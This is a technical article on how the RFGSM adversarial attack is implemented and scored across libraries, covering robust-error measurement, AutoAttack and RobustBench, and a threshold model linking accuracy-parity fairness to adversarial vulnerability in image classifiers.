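The "fast" FGSM is closer to RFGSM, since it also takes one random step and one gradient step, but it wastes less of the budget when the loss is linear. With an epsilon of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, a pixel value starts up to 8 brightness levels from its original, moves 10 in the gradient's direction, and is clipped to within 8 of the original. Five-eighths of the possible starts lead to the full movement of 8, and the average movement is 6.9. This is 86% of what FGSM achieves, compared with 50% for RFGSM when alpha is half of epsilon.

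### How RFGSM changed in Torchattacks

Torchattacks, Kim's library, matters here because the researchers who compared fair and unfair classifiers ran its RFGSM. Kim's paper writes the attack as a loop:

x₀ = x + α · sign(noise)

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + (ε − α) · sign(g_t))

If the loop runs once, this is the 2017 attack, and the clip changes nothing. But Kim's example sets epsilon to 8/255 and alpha to 4/255 and runs two steps, so it computes two gradients and differs from the definition it cites.

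The library's first versions stayed closer to the original. *How to use the torchattacks.torchattacks.Attacks function in torchattacks*, a page of code examples from the software-security company Snyk, shows RFGSM with defaults of 16/255 for epsilon, 8/255 for alpha and one iteration. Tramèr and colleagues used nearly the same epsilon on photographs, 16/256, and also set alpha to half of epsilon. A later copy on Snyk, from after Kim split the library into separate modules, has the same defaults.

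In those early versions, running more than one iteration could change a pixel value by more than epsilon. A loop in the same file, almost certainly RFGSM's because it moves by epsilon minus alpha, clips the image to the valid pixel range but not to within epsilon of the original. One iteration stays within that limit. Two iterations at the default settings could move a value by 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 brightness steps, when the limit is 16. With an epsilon of 8/255, an alpha of 2/255 and ten iterations, a value could move by 62 steps, nearly eight times the limit. The formula in Kim's 2020 paper includes the missing clip.

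The current documentation of Torchattacks gives RFGSM defaults of 8/255 for epsilon, 2/255 for alpha and 10 steps, the same as for PGD and the basic iterative method. With these defaults, RFGSM is an iterative attack that computes ten times as many gradients as the 2017 attack and differs from PGD mainly in the kind of random start.

The documentation leaves the size of the gradient step unclear. It calls alpha the "step size", as it does for PGD, where alpha is the length of each gradient step. If alpha has the same meaning in RFGSM, the attack moves by 2/255 at a time. But Kim's paper also calls alpha a step size, directly below the formula in which the gradient step is epsilon minus alpha, and by that formula RFGSM moves by 6/255. The second reading is more likely, since it matches both the paper and the early code.

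The defaults that applied in 2022, when the fairness comparison first appeared, are also uncertain. Kim released version 3.2.4 in December 2021, 3.2.5 in March 2022 and 3.2.6 in April 2022. Kim's *Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch*, the description that accompanies version 3.2.6, lists RFGSM only as "Random initialization + FGSM" and gives no defaults. That phrase fits a single-step attack, but it may have stayed the same after the code changed. The change log in PyPI's *Adversarial-Attacks-Pytorch* covers the versions up to 1.2. It lists RFGSM among the attacks available by version 0.3 and mentions no change to its step or defaults. The default number of gradient steps later rose from one to ten, but neither document dates the change. In a 2022 paper, "RFGSM with default settings" could therefore refer to either the one-step or the ten-step attack.

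Like RFGSM, the name APGD has changed meaning in Torchattacks. In Kim's 2020 paper, APGD is averaged PGD, which averages several gradients to attack models that behave randomly. In the current documentation, APGD is a different attack, taken from AutoAttack, and the averaging attack is called EOTPGD.

### One input value under three versions

A single pixel illustrates these differences. Suppose its original value is 100 out of 255, epsilon is 8 brightness steps and alpha is 2. The random step moves the pixel to 98 or 102. For simplicity, suppose also that the sign of its gradient depends only on its own value.

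The table gives the final value for two kinds of loss. The first rises with brightness throughout the box, so the best value for the attacker is 108. The second peaks at 103 and falls equally fast on both sides.

| Version of RFGSM | Rising loss, from 98 | Rising loss, from 102 | Peak at 103, from 98 | Peak at 103, from 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient, step of 6 (2017) | 104 | 108 | 104 | 108 |
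| Ten gradients, steps of 6 | 108 | 108 | 98 | 102 |
| Ten gradients, steps of 2 | 108 | 108 | 102 | 102 |

On the rising loss, the 2017 attack stops at 104 because its random step goes in the wrong direction. Both ten-step versions reach 108, where FGSM would have ended. The extra gradients remove the disadvantage of the random step described in the previous section, so the ten-step attack is stronger on a loss that is close to linear.

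On the peaked loss, the result depends on the step length. Steps of 2 bring the pixel to 102, one away from the peak, from either start. With steps of 6, a pixel starting at 98 overshoots the peak to 104, returns to 98, and keeps alternating, so after ten steps it is back where it began. The average distance from the peak over the two starts is then 3, the same as with one gradient or no perturbation. A reader who knows that epsilon was 8/255, alpha 2/255 and the number of steps 10 still cannot tell which of the last two rows applies without knowing the formula in the code.

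### What more gradients do to measured accuracy

A small test by Kim suggests how much the number of gradients an attack uses can matter on real networks. It compares FGSM and PGD, not RFGSM, on the first 50 images of CIFAR-10. A normally trained network had 34% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. A network from Wong and colleagues had 48% and 44%, and another adversarially trained network had 62% and 58%. With only 50 images, the 34% has a standard error of nearly seven points, which is far too small to explain the fall to zero.

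Whether an attack uses one gradient or ten is therefore likely to matter most for networks without adversarial training, such as classifiers trained only for accuracy, or for accuracy and fairness.

Two other attack libraries, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, gave exactly the same accuracies as Torchattacks for FGSM and PGD in this test, so different programs can agree when they implement the same attack with the same settings. Their results differed for an l2 attack by Carlini and Wagner. On the network from Wong and colleagues, accuracy was 14% with Torchattacks, 32% with Foolbox and 24% with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The average perturbation lengths were also different, at 0.61, 0.41 and 0.70 respectively, so the three accuracies do not measure robustness to the same size of change. Kim had left out a search over one of the attack's settings because it takes too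 long. That is reasonable for a library, but it means that the attack it runs under that name is not the full original.

### RFGSM in other programs

Hyperion, a speech-processing toolkit, implements the original definition. Its code (Villalba, 2020, *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.rand_fgsm_attack*) stops with an error unless alpha is smaller than epsilon. It then follows the steps of the 2017 definition, computing a single gradient at the shifted input. The code has no loop and no setting for the number of steps, so a user cannot accidentally make the attack iterative.

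MindArmour, a security library for Huawei's machine-learning framework MindSpore, performs RFGSM's two steps in the wrong order. Its random version of FGSM computes the gradient at the original input and adds the random step afterwards, according to MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.gradient_method* (2019). The documentation cites the 2017 paper, and the step sizes match the paper's, with alpha set to half of epsilon by default. The order makes no difference when the loss is linear.

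On a curved loss, the order of the two steps matters a great deal. In the one-dimensional example with an epsilon of 0.1 and an alpha of 0.05, the slope at the original input points the wrong way, so MindArmour's gradient step goes to −0.05, and the random step then goes to −0.1 or back to zero. The loss falls by 0.045 on average, whereas the 2017 attack raises it by 0.045. MindArmour's version would be a poor test for gradient masking, because its random step still uses up part of epsilon but comes too late to change where the gradient is computed.

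The meaning of alpha also varies. A configuration file on OpenI, a code-hosting site, sets up seven RFGSM attacks with epsilon between 0.1 and 0.4 and alpha fixed at 0.5. Under the 2017 formula, these values would make the gradient step negative and lower the loss. The program probably treats alpha as a fraction of epsilon, which would make 0.5 the usual half of epsilon.

### What a study has to report

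Another researcher needs the following to repeat an RFGSM measurement:

- Epsilon, and the scale of the pixel values it refers to. Torchattacks requires images between 0 and 1. Kim advises users to put any standardisation inside the model, as its first layer. MindArmour instead defines epsilon as a proportion of the data range, so its default of 0.07 is about 18 brightness steps.
- Alpha, and what it does. It can be the random step, the gradient step or a fraction of epsilon, and one line with the update formula removes the doubt.
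- The number of gradient steps, even if it is one, and whether the program projects back into the box after each.
- The number of restarts, and whether an input counts as fooled if any of them succeeds. RFGSM in Torchattacks has no setting for restarts, but a user can combine several copies of an attack, as Kim shows for PGD.
- The library and its version. Defaults change, and so do faults. The change log on PyPI records that version 1.0 corrected invalid accuracy figures, which had appeared when the attack returned images as whole numbers.
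- The random seed, if the aim is to reproduce the same perturbed images. Kim warns that a fixed seed is not enough on a graphics processor, where some operations give slightly different results each time, and recommends switching on PyTorch's deterministic mode.

A study could report these details in a sentence or two, for example by stating that it used RFGSM from Torchattacks 3.2.6 on images scaled from 0 to 1, with ε = 8/255, a random sign step of 4/255, one gradient step of 4/255 and no restarts.

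## How an attack becomes a robustness score, and when the score misleads

RFGSM produces one perturbed version of each image in a test set, and a researcher scores robustness by counting how many of these the classifier gets wrong. The count can mislead because the classifier got some of the images wrong before the attack, and because another perturbation within the same budget may still cause an error where RFGSM did not.

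### Natural, boundary and robust error

Let f(x) be the class that a model predicts for the input x, let y be the true label, and let δ be a perturbation. For a given budget epsilon, three error rates describe the model:

- The natural error is the share of inputs with f(x) ≠ y.
- The boundary error is the share of inputs with f(x) = y for which some δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y.
- The robust error is the share of inputs for which some δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y.

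The robust error is the sum of the other two. A perturbation of zero is always within the budget, so every input that the model already misclassifies counts towards the robust error. The model classifies every other input that counts towards it correctly, but some perturbation within the budget flips the prediction, which is the definition of the boundary error. No input can belong to both groups, so their shares add up to the robust error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses this decomposition to design a training method.

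A classifier can have a low boundary error because it ignores its input. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate in stripes of width epsilon. A classifier that labels every input correctly has a natural error of 0%, but every input lies within epsilon of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50% and a boundary error of 0%. Its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible in this example.

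### From counts to percentages

Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 test images before any attack, and an attack flips 270 more. The natural error is 10%, the measured boundary error is 27% and the measured robust error is 37%. Many studies instead report robust accuracy, which is 63% here, or the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack flips (270 of 900, or 30%).

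A program that measures accuracy only on the perturbed images can slightly understate the error. If the attack accidentally corrects 5 of the 100 images that the model had misclassified, the program reports an error of 36.5%. The right figure is still 37%, because the attacker could have left those five images alone.

When two models have different natural errors, the choice of figure can decide which one looks more robust. In this invented example, both models face the same attack on the same 1,000 images:

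| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | 100 | 200 |
| Flipped by the attack | 270 | 240 |
| Natural error | 10% | 20% |
| Measured boundary error | 27% | 24% |
| Measured robust error | 37% | 44% |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 30% |

Model B is less vulnerable than model A by boundary error, more vulnerable by robust error, and equally vulnerable by success rate. Robust error measures how often a model is wrong under attack. The success rate is better than the boundary error for judging whether a training method has made correct predictions easier to overturn, because the boundary error can never exceed 100% minus the natural error. The attack flipped fewer of model B's images partly because model B had classified only 800 correctly before the attack.

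The success rate can also mislead, because it is calculated on different images for each model. Suppose model A correctly classifies the same 800 images as model B, plus 100 harder ones, and the attack has a 30% success rate against both models. If it flips 90 of model A's predictions on the harder images, it flips only 180 on the 800 shared images, or 22.5%, compared with 30% for model B. The two success rates are equal only because model A's includes the harder images. The most informative figure for comparing two training methods is therefore the success rate on the images that both models classify correctly, reported next to the two natural errors.

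*On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares fair and natural classifiers by their boundary errors under RFGSM. A fair classifier's lower accuracy can hide an increase in the attack's success rate. But if its natural error and boundary error are both higher, its success rate must be higher too, because the attack flips more images out of a smaller number of correctly classified ones.

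### The curve of error against epsilon

Running the attack with a single budget, epsilon, gives one point on a curve of error against epsilon. Researchers plot the rest by repeating the attack at several values of epsilon. The curve also helps them find mistakes, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines with a checklist of common flaws, recommends several checks based on it.

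At a budget of zero, the robust error equals the natural error. If the two differ, the evaluation code is wrong. One possible cause is a PyTorch model left in training mode, where some networks use dropout, which sets random values to zero and makes the predictions vary between runs.

At a very large budget, the attack should always succeed. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an epsilon of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is at most 10%. With an epsilon of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so the robust accuracy of any model that uses more than one label is zero. If accuracy under an attack stays well above these levels, the attack is missing perturbations that exist. RFGSM may fail this test even on an ordinary network, because one gradient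 is a poor guide to the loss so far from the original image. A failure shows that the measured error is too low at that budget, but doesn't identify the cause.

The true robust error can never fall as epsilon rises, because the larger box of allowed perturbations contains the smaller one, but the error measured by RFGSM can fall. For example, the attack may fool a classifier when it moves every pixel of an image by 4 brightness steps, but overshoot and fail when it moves them by 8. The remedy is to count an image as fooled at a given epsilon if the attack fooled it at that budget or any smaller one.

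The curve also shows which budgets can separate two models. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports that an image network with ordinary training classified 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 0% under PGD at 8/255. Its robust error at that budget is therefore 100%, or very close to it. If two networks have both reached 100%, the one with the higher natural error has the lower boundary error, because it has fewer correct predictions to lose. Any gap that RFGSM measures between their robust errors comes from how well a single gradient step works on each. A comparison of classifiers without adversarial training needs budgets small enough that some images are safe from every attack within the budget.

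Even below that level, the order of two models can depend on the budget, because their curves can cross. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, examined published defences at budgets other than the usual one. On ImageNet, all 10 models moved by at least two places in an l-infinity ranking. They recommend computing the whole curve from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. If an attack finds such a perturbation of size d(x) for each input x, the measured robust accuracy at any ε is the share of inputs with d(x) > ε. One run per image therefore gives the complete curve, which by construction never rises as ε grows.

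*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also favors curves over success rates at a single budget. It adds that researchers often compare attacks by incompatible measures, such as the success rate in one study and the median perturbation size in another.

### Why a measured error is a lower bound

An image counts toward the robust error if any perturbation in the box fools the model. RFGSM tries only one, so when it fails, another perturbation in the box might still succeed. The error that RFGSM measures on a test set can therefore be lower than the robust error on that set but never higher, as long as the program keeps each perturbation within the budget.

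No practical method computes the exact robust error of a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) point out in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for very small networks, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. Unlike attacks, certification methods give an upper bound on the robust error, by proving for particular images that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. This bound is often much too high unless the network was trained for certification.

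When both bounds are good, they can narrow the robust error to a small range. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a digit classifier whose creators had certified that at least 93.32% of its predictions withstand any perturbation up to 0.3. The strongest combination of attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its robust error on the test digits lies between 6.04% and 6.68%.

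With attacks alone, there is no upper limit, and this is a serious problem for comparisons. Let R be a model's robust error and M the part of it that the attack misses, so that the measured error is R − M. The measured difference between models A and B is then

(R_A − M_A) − (R_B − M_B) = (R_A − R_B) − (M_A − M_B)

The comparison is right only if the attack misses about as much on both models, or if the difference in what it misses is small compared with the true difference. Suppose the measured errors are 37% for model A and 30% for model B. If the attack misses 3 points on A and 30 on B, the true robust errors are 40% for A and 60% for B, so B is the weaker model despite its lower measured error. Testing more images would not fix the mistake, because it does not come from sampling.

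### An example in which the ranking changes twice

A real case comes from the photograph tests in which Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect of the random step. The table adds their attack with two gradient steps and gives the share of photographs that two of the networks misclassified. All three attacks had the same budget:

| Attack | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | Apparently more robust |
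|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 26.6% | 50.7% | Inception v3 |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% | 56.3% | Inception ResNet v2 |
| Two gradient steps | 58.3% | 69.9% | Inception v3 |

Each attack ranks the two networks in the opposite order from the attack above it. The smallest gap, 8.5 points, is far larger than the sampling error. The natural errors, 22.0% for Inception v3 and 19.6% for Inception ResNet v2, are too close to explain the reversals. Ranking the networks by boundary error or success rate gives the same three orders.

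The reversals happen because each attack suits one network better than the other. The random step helps most on the adversarially trained Inception v3, whose gradients are masked. Inception ResNet v2 has a reasonably good gradient from the start, so a second gradient step helps more than a random one.

Even the highest figure for each network does not show which network is weaker, because both figures are only lower bounds. The robust error is at least 64.8% for Inception v3 and at least 69.9% for Inception ResNet v2. A better estimate would combine the attacks image by image, counting a photograph as fooled if any of the three succeeds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this method over choosing the attack with the best average. Two attacks that each fool 30% of the images might together fool 30%, if they succeed on the same ones, or as many as 60%.

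The same guidelines advise checking that iterative attacks do better than single-step attacks. The adversarially trained Inception v3 fails this check, because its error is 58.3% under the iterative attack and 64.8% under the single-step attack with the random step. This alone would have been reason to distrust its low error in the first row.

### How a confident model can look robust

Misleading gradients are one way for an attack to fail. A model can also be so confident that its gradient vanishes. Take a model with two classes, and let p be the probability that it gives the true one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

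g = (1 − p) · (gradient of the wrong class's score − gradient of the true class's score)

The factor 1 − p shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It is about 0.12 when the true class's score is ahead by 2, and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when the lead is 20. RFGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless rounding turns it into zero. At a lead of 20, a program using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds p to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower the true class's score becomes zero. At a lead of 110, the rest also rounds to zero.

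The gradient step then leaves the image unchanged. Only the random step alters it, so the measured error is roughly what random noise of size alpha would cause. The random step does not fix this, because a model this confident about an image is usually just as confident about the same image with a little noise.

Multiplying all of the model's scores by 55 turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 110 and stops the attack from working, but it doesn't make the model any harder to fool. The highest score remains the highest for every possible input, so every prediction and the robust error stay the same.

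Croce and Hein found this effect in a published defence for CIFAR-10. When they ran PGD with 100 steps, the gradient was zero for almost every input value, and the attack did very little. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss made the attack much more effective. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size but still uses cross-entropy left the network with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on unperturbed images. Other attacks reduced the accuracy to 40.22%.

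Another network in the same tests had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack. With a different loss, the same method reduced the accuracy to 0.49%. The replacement is called the difference of logits ratio. If z_y is the true class's score, z_other the highest score among the remaining classes, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall, it is

loss = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

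For scores of 12, 9 and 2, with the true class first, the loss is −3/10 = −0.3. Multiplying the scores by ten gives −30/100, the same loss, so scaling up a model's scores does not weaken the attack.

Near-zero gradients can distort any comparison between models that differ in confidence, and a change to the training loss may well alter confidence. A researcher can easily check for this problem by counting the entries of the input gradient that are exactly zero, then dividing the model's logits by 10 or 100 and running RFGSM again. If the error jumps, the first measurement of it was too low.

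### AutoAttack and RobustBench

One attack can miss adversarial examples that another would find, so evaluators usually run several different ones. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks and counts the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a form of the difference of logits ratio to target nine wrong classes in turn. Both start with a step size of twice epsilon. At set points, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best image found so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the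 model.

For an image that is still classified correctly after every attack in AutoAttack, the two versions of PGD alone compute about 1,000 gradients, while RFGSM computes one. But AutoAttack doesn't require the user to choose step sizes, which removes a common source of error.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for 8. The network that Wong and colleagues had trained with a random start and a single gradient step fell only from 46.06% to 43.21%. For other models, the results reversed the published order. One CIFAR-10 defence had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for an older network trained on PGD. Under AutoAttack, the newer defence scored 36.45% and the older network scored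 44.04%.

RobustBench, a public ranking that started soon afterwards, applies AutoAttack to every model at a fixed budget. In the l-infinity rankings, the budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. By 2021 RobustBench contained more than 120 evaluations. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that use randomness to classify an image, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

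They also accept results from other attacks because AutoAttack can miss perturbations too. On one model, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient attacks had finished. An attack with less information about the model should not normally do better, so this was a sign of masked gradients. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

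### Attacks adapted to the model

To build an adaptive attack, researchers study the model's design to find out why standard attacks fail on it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls tests without adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited use, since a defence can pass them by making only the attacks that researchers happen to run fail. The paper also warns against testing a model with the attack it was trained on.

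Boytsov and colleagues showed in 2024 how much difference an adaptive attack can make. They placed a small network, designed to remove noise from images, in front of a trained classifier and trained only the small network on perturbed images, very gently and for at most one pass through the data. The small network hardly changed the images, yet gradient attacks on the combined model mostly failed. For the adaptive attack, they computed perturbations on the classifier alone and then applied them to the combined model.

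The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an attack budget of 8/255, for classifiers adversarially trained at 2/255. The ensemble uses one of three such models, picked at random, for each prediction.

| | Unperturbed | After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | After adding Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

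The ensemble's 90.8% under AutoAttack would have placed it well above the best CIFAR-10 model then on RobustBench, which had 71.1%. RobustBench would not have accepted the ensemble, but researchers can still run AutoAttack on a random model. The program only prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues describe as easy to miss. The recommended version for random models contains only gradient attacks, and the 90.8% comes from that version with Square Attack added.

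The single model is more worrying in one respect, because it makes no random choices and AutoAttack's estimate of its accuracy was still at least 25.8 points too high. A careful user would have noticed a problem, because Square Attack did much better than the gradient attacks. Another warning sign was that, for models with the front network, accuracy fell slowly as epsilon increased and did not reach zero even at an epsilon of 1.

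AutoAttack's misleading results came from the front network, not from a general failure on random models. Without the front network, AutoAttack measured 29%, 42% and 47% accuracy on ensembles of three different networks, slightly below the averages of 30%, 47% and 52% that PGD gave for the individual networks.

In July 2026, RobustBench still based its ranking on AutoAttack, according to Scionis and colleagues. They object mainly that AutoAttack comes with no measure of how much it misses, so a high robust accuracy can result from either a strong defence or a weak attack. They propose running a large pool of minimum-norm attacks and recording the smallest perturbation any of them finds for each image. They can then judge a smaller set of attacks, chosen to fit a limit on computation, by how close its results come to those of the full pool.

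They tested their selections on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks. The selections did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to 10 of these defences in the l-infinity norm and up to all 13 in some other norms. This is an improvement, but even the full pool of attacks gives only the best result found so far. If every attack in the pool misses a perturbation that fools the classifier, the evaluation does not detect it, so the measured robust error is a lower bound.

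### What RFGSM is still good for

RFGSM is a weak test of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises researchers never to use FGSM as their only attack, because a model can defeat a single gradient step without being robust. The same reasoning applies to RFGSM, so a low error under it is almost no evidence of robustness.

A high error under RFGSM does show that a model is vulnerable. Each time the attack flips the model's prediction on an image within the budget, it proves that the model is vulnerable there, even if other attacks fail on the same image. If the robust error under RFGSM is 37% on a test set, the true robust error on that set is at least 37%. Anyone can confirm the result by checking the size of each perturbation and running the model on the perturbed images.

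RFGSM is also useful as a quick first check, for instance when a researcher has dozens of models trained with different settings and wants to discard the obviously fragile ones. Running it before a stronger attack can save time too. In the example with 1,000 images, the model already misclassifies 370 after RFGSM, so a slower attack needs to be run on only the other 630. AutoAttack works the same way, running each attack only on the images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

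If RFGSM flips 40% of a fair classifier's correct predictions and 30% of a natural classifier's, the fair classifier is vulnerable on at least 40% of its correct predictions. To conclude that it is the more vulnerable of the two, a researcher also needs evidence that RFGSM did not miss perturbations that would flip many of the natural classifier's other 70%.

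## What makes a classifier fair, and why fairness could bring inputs closer to the decision boundary

Tran and colleagues use a very simple classifier to explain why fairness could make predictions easier to overturn. Its robust error can be calculated exactly, without relying on an attack that might miss a perturbation. In their model, giving two groups the same error rate moves the decision boundary, the border between inputs with different predicted labels, into a region that contains many inputs. The mathematics is mostly correct, but it depends on premises that many real classifiers do not meet.

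### Accuracy parity

Tran and colleagues count a classifier as fair if it satisfies accuracy parity. Every group's error rate must lie within a tolerance of the overall error rate:

|error rate of group a − overall error rate| ≤ tolerance, for every group a

A protected attribute, such as ethnicity or gender, determines the groups and is not an input to the classifier. For example, if the overall error rate is 10% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, every group's error rate must be between 8% and 12% for the classifier to be fair. All kinds of error count equally.

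Two other common notions of fairness are demographic parity and equalised odds. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give the positive label to the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

A classifier can satisfy accuracy parity but violate demographic parity and equalised odds. Suppose a lender's classifier assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants would repay a loan, and the classifier wrongly rejects 10 of them but makes no other mistakes. In group B, 20 would repay, and the classifier approves them all, along with 10 who would default. Both groups have an error rate of 10%, so accuracy parity holds. Demographic parity fails because the classifier approves 40 applicants from group A and 30 from group B. Equalised odds fails because the classifier rejects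 a fifth of the applicants who would repay in group A and none in group B.

### Training with a fairness penalty or a group loss

The main training method in the study adds a penalty to the loss:

L + λ · (|L_A − L| + |L_B − L| + …)

Here L is the average loss over all training examples, L_A is the average over group A, and so on. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.2 on group A and 0.6 on an equally large group B, while another has 0.45 on both. Without the penalty, the first model is preferable because its average loss is 0.4. Its penalty term is also 0.4 before it is multiplied by λ, so the second model has the lower total loss when λ is above 0.125.

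A large λ can reward training for making the classifier worse on the group that is better off. With two equally large groups, of which B has the higher loss, the formula simplifies to

(½ − λ) · L_A + (½ + λ) · L_B

If λ is greater than ½, the weight on group A's loss is negative, so raising that loss lowers the total until the two groups' losses are equal. Tran and colleagues set λ to 1 and 2 in their main comparison.

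The other method concentrates training on the groups with the highest losses. The longer preprint of the study, *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), covers a version controlled by an exponent q. In the usual form of this method, each group's influence on a training step is proportional to its loss raised to the power q. If group A's loss is 0.2 and group B's is 0.6, group B has three times the influence of group A when q is 1, and nine times when q is 2. When q is 0, both groups have the same influence, which is equivalent to ordinary training if they are the same size. As q grows, the method comes closer to minimising the highest group loss.

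In this comparison, an "unfair" classifier is one trained for accuracy alone, with λ or q set to zero. The word refers only to how the classifier was trained. If the groups are equally easy to classify, a natural classifier may satisfy accuracy parity without any penalty.

Conversely, a penalty does not guarantee accuracy parity, because both methods compare losses, whereas accuracy parity compares error rates. Suppose a two-class model gives the true label a probability of 0.55 on each of ten inputs from group A. It classifies all of them correctly, with an average loss of about 0.6. In group B, it gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on nine inputs and about 0.0065 on the tenth. The average loss is the same, so the penalty is zero, but group B's error rate is 10%, compared with zero in group A.

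### A classifier with a single threshold

The theory of Tran and colleagues rests on these premises:

1. Each input is a single number, x.
2. There are two classes, negative and positive, and they are equally common.
3. The classes are also the protected groups, so accuracy parity means that the classifier errs as often on negative inputs as on positive ones.
4. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The negative class has mean m₁ and standard deviation 1. The positive class has a higher mean, m₂, and a larger standard deviation, K.
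5. The classifier predicts "positive" if x is above a threshold, which lies somewhere between the two means.

The third premise ties the theory to accuracy parity. Demographic parity would require the classifier to predict "positive" as often for negative inputs as for positive ones, which would make it useless. Equalised odds would impose no constraint, because it compares inputs from different groups that share a true label, and here each label belongs to a single group.

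Let D = m₂ − m₁ be the distance between the means. The natural threshold minimises the natural error, so it lies where the two bell curves cross. To the left of that point negative inputs are more common, and to the right positive inputs are. Solving for the crossing gives

natural threshold = m₁ − D/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) · √(2(K² − 1) ln K + D²)

The fair threshold gives both classes the same error rate, which happens when it is the same number of standard deviations from both means:

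fair threshold = m₁ + D/(K + 1)

Minimising the higher of the two error rates gives the same threshold, since moving it in either direction raises one of the rates. In this model, a strong penalty and a very large q therefore result in the same threshold.

The robust threshold minimises the robust error at a budget ε. The attacker can move any input by ε towards the wrong side, which has the same effect on the errors as moving the means closer together by ε each. Replacing m₁ by m₁ + ε and D by D − 2ε in the natural formula gives

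robust threshold = m₁ − (D − (K² + 1)ε)/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) · √(2(K² − 1) ln K + (D − 2ε)²)

Tran and colleagues prove that these thresholds always come in the same order:

m₁ + ε ≤ fair ≤ natural ≤ robust ≤ m₂ − ε

The theorem requires that ε ≤ D/2 and that K is greater than 1 but at most the smaller of exp((D − 2ε)²/2) and D/ε − 1. Under these conditions, the fair classifier has the highest robust error of the three classifiers and the robust classifier has the lowest. Their boundary errors are ranked the same way if ε ≤ D/4 and K + 1/K ≤ D/ε − 2.

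This order results from the difference in spread between the classes. The natural classifier makes more errors on the positive class because positive inputs are widely scattered and many lie among the negative ones. Equalising the error rates means moving the threshold left, towards the centre of the negative class, where inputs are densest, whereas a robust threshold moves right, away from those inputs.

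### The example with means of −1 and 1

The table applies the formulas to means of −1 and 1, with K = 5 and ε = 0.1. The errors are calculated from the normal distribution.

| Classifier | Threshold | Error on the negative class | Error on the positive class | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.67 | 36.9% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 2.3% | 39.2% |
| Natural | 0.79 | 3.6% | 48.4% | 26.0% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
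| Robust | 0.89 | 2.9% | 49.2% | 26.0% | 0.8% | 26.8% |

The fair classifier's robust error is 12.4 points higher than the natural classifier's. Of this gap, 10.9 points are accuracy lost to fairness, since the fair classifier gets those inputs wrong even without an attack. The remaining 1.5 points or so are added vulnerability, so describing the whole gap as a loss of robustness would exaggerate the effect about eightfold.

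Still, the increase in vulnerability is large in relative terms. The best possible attack overturns 3.6% of the fair classifier's correct predictions, about three times the natural classifier's share of 1.1%.

The entire increase comes from the negative class. The share of negative inputs that the attacker can flip rises from 0.9% to 3.8%, while the share of positive inputs stays at about 0.8%. The positive class, which fairness is meant to help here, also has fewer errors than before.

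In this example, fairness moves the threshold much further than robustness does. The fair threshold is 1.46 to the left of the natural one. The robust threshold is only 0.10 to the right, and it lowers the robust error by just 0.04 points, too little to show in the table. The two shifts are consistent with Tran and colleagues' claim that fairness and robustness pull the classifier in opposite directions.

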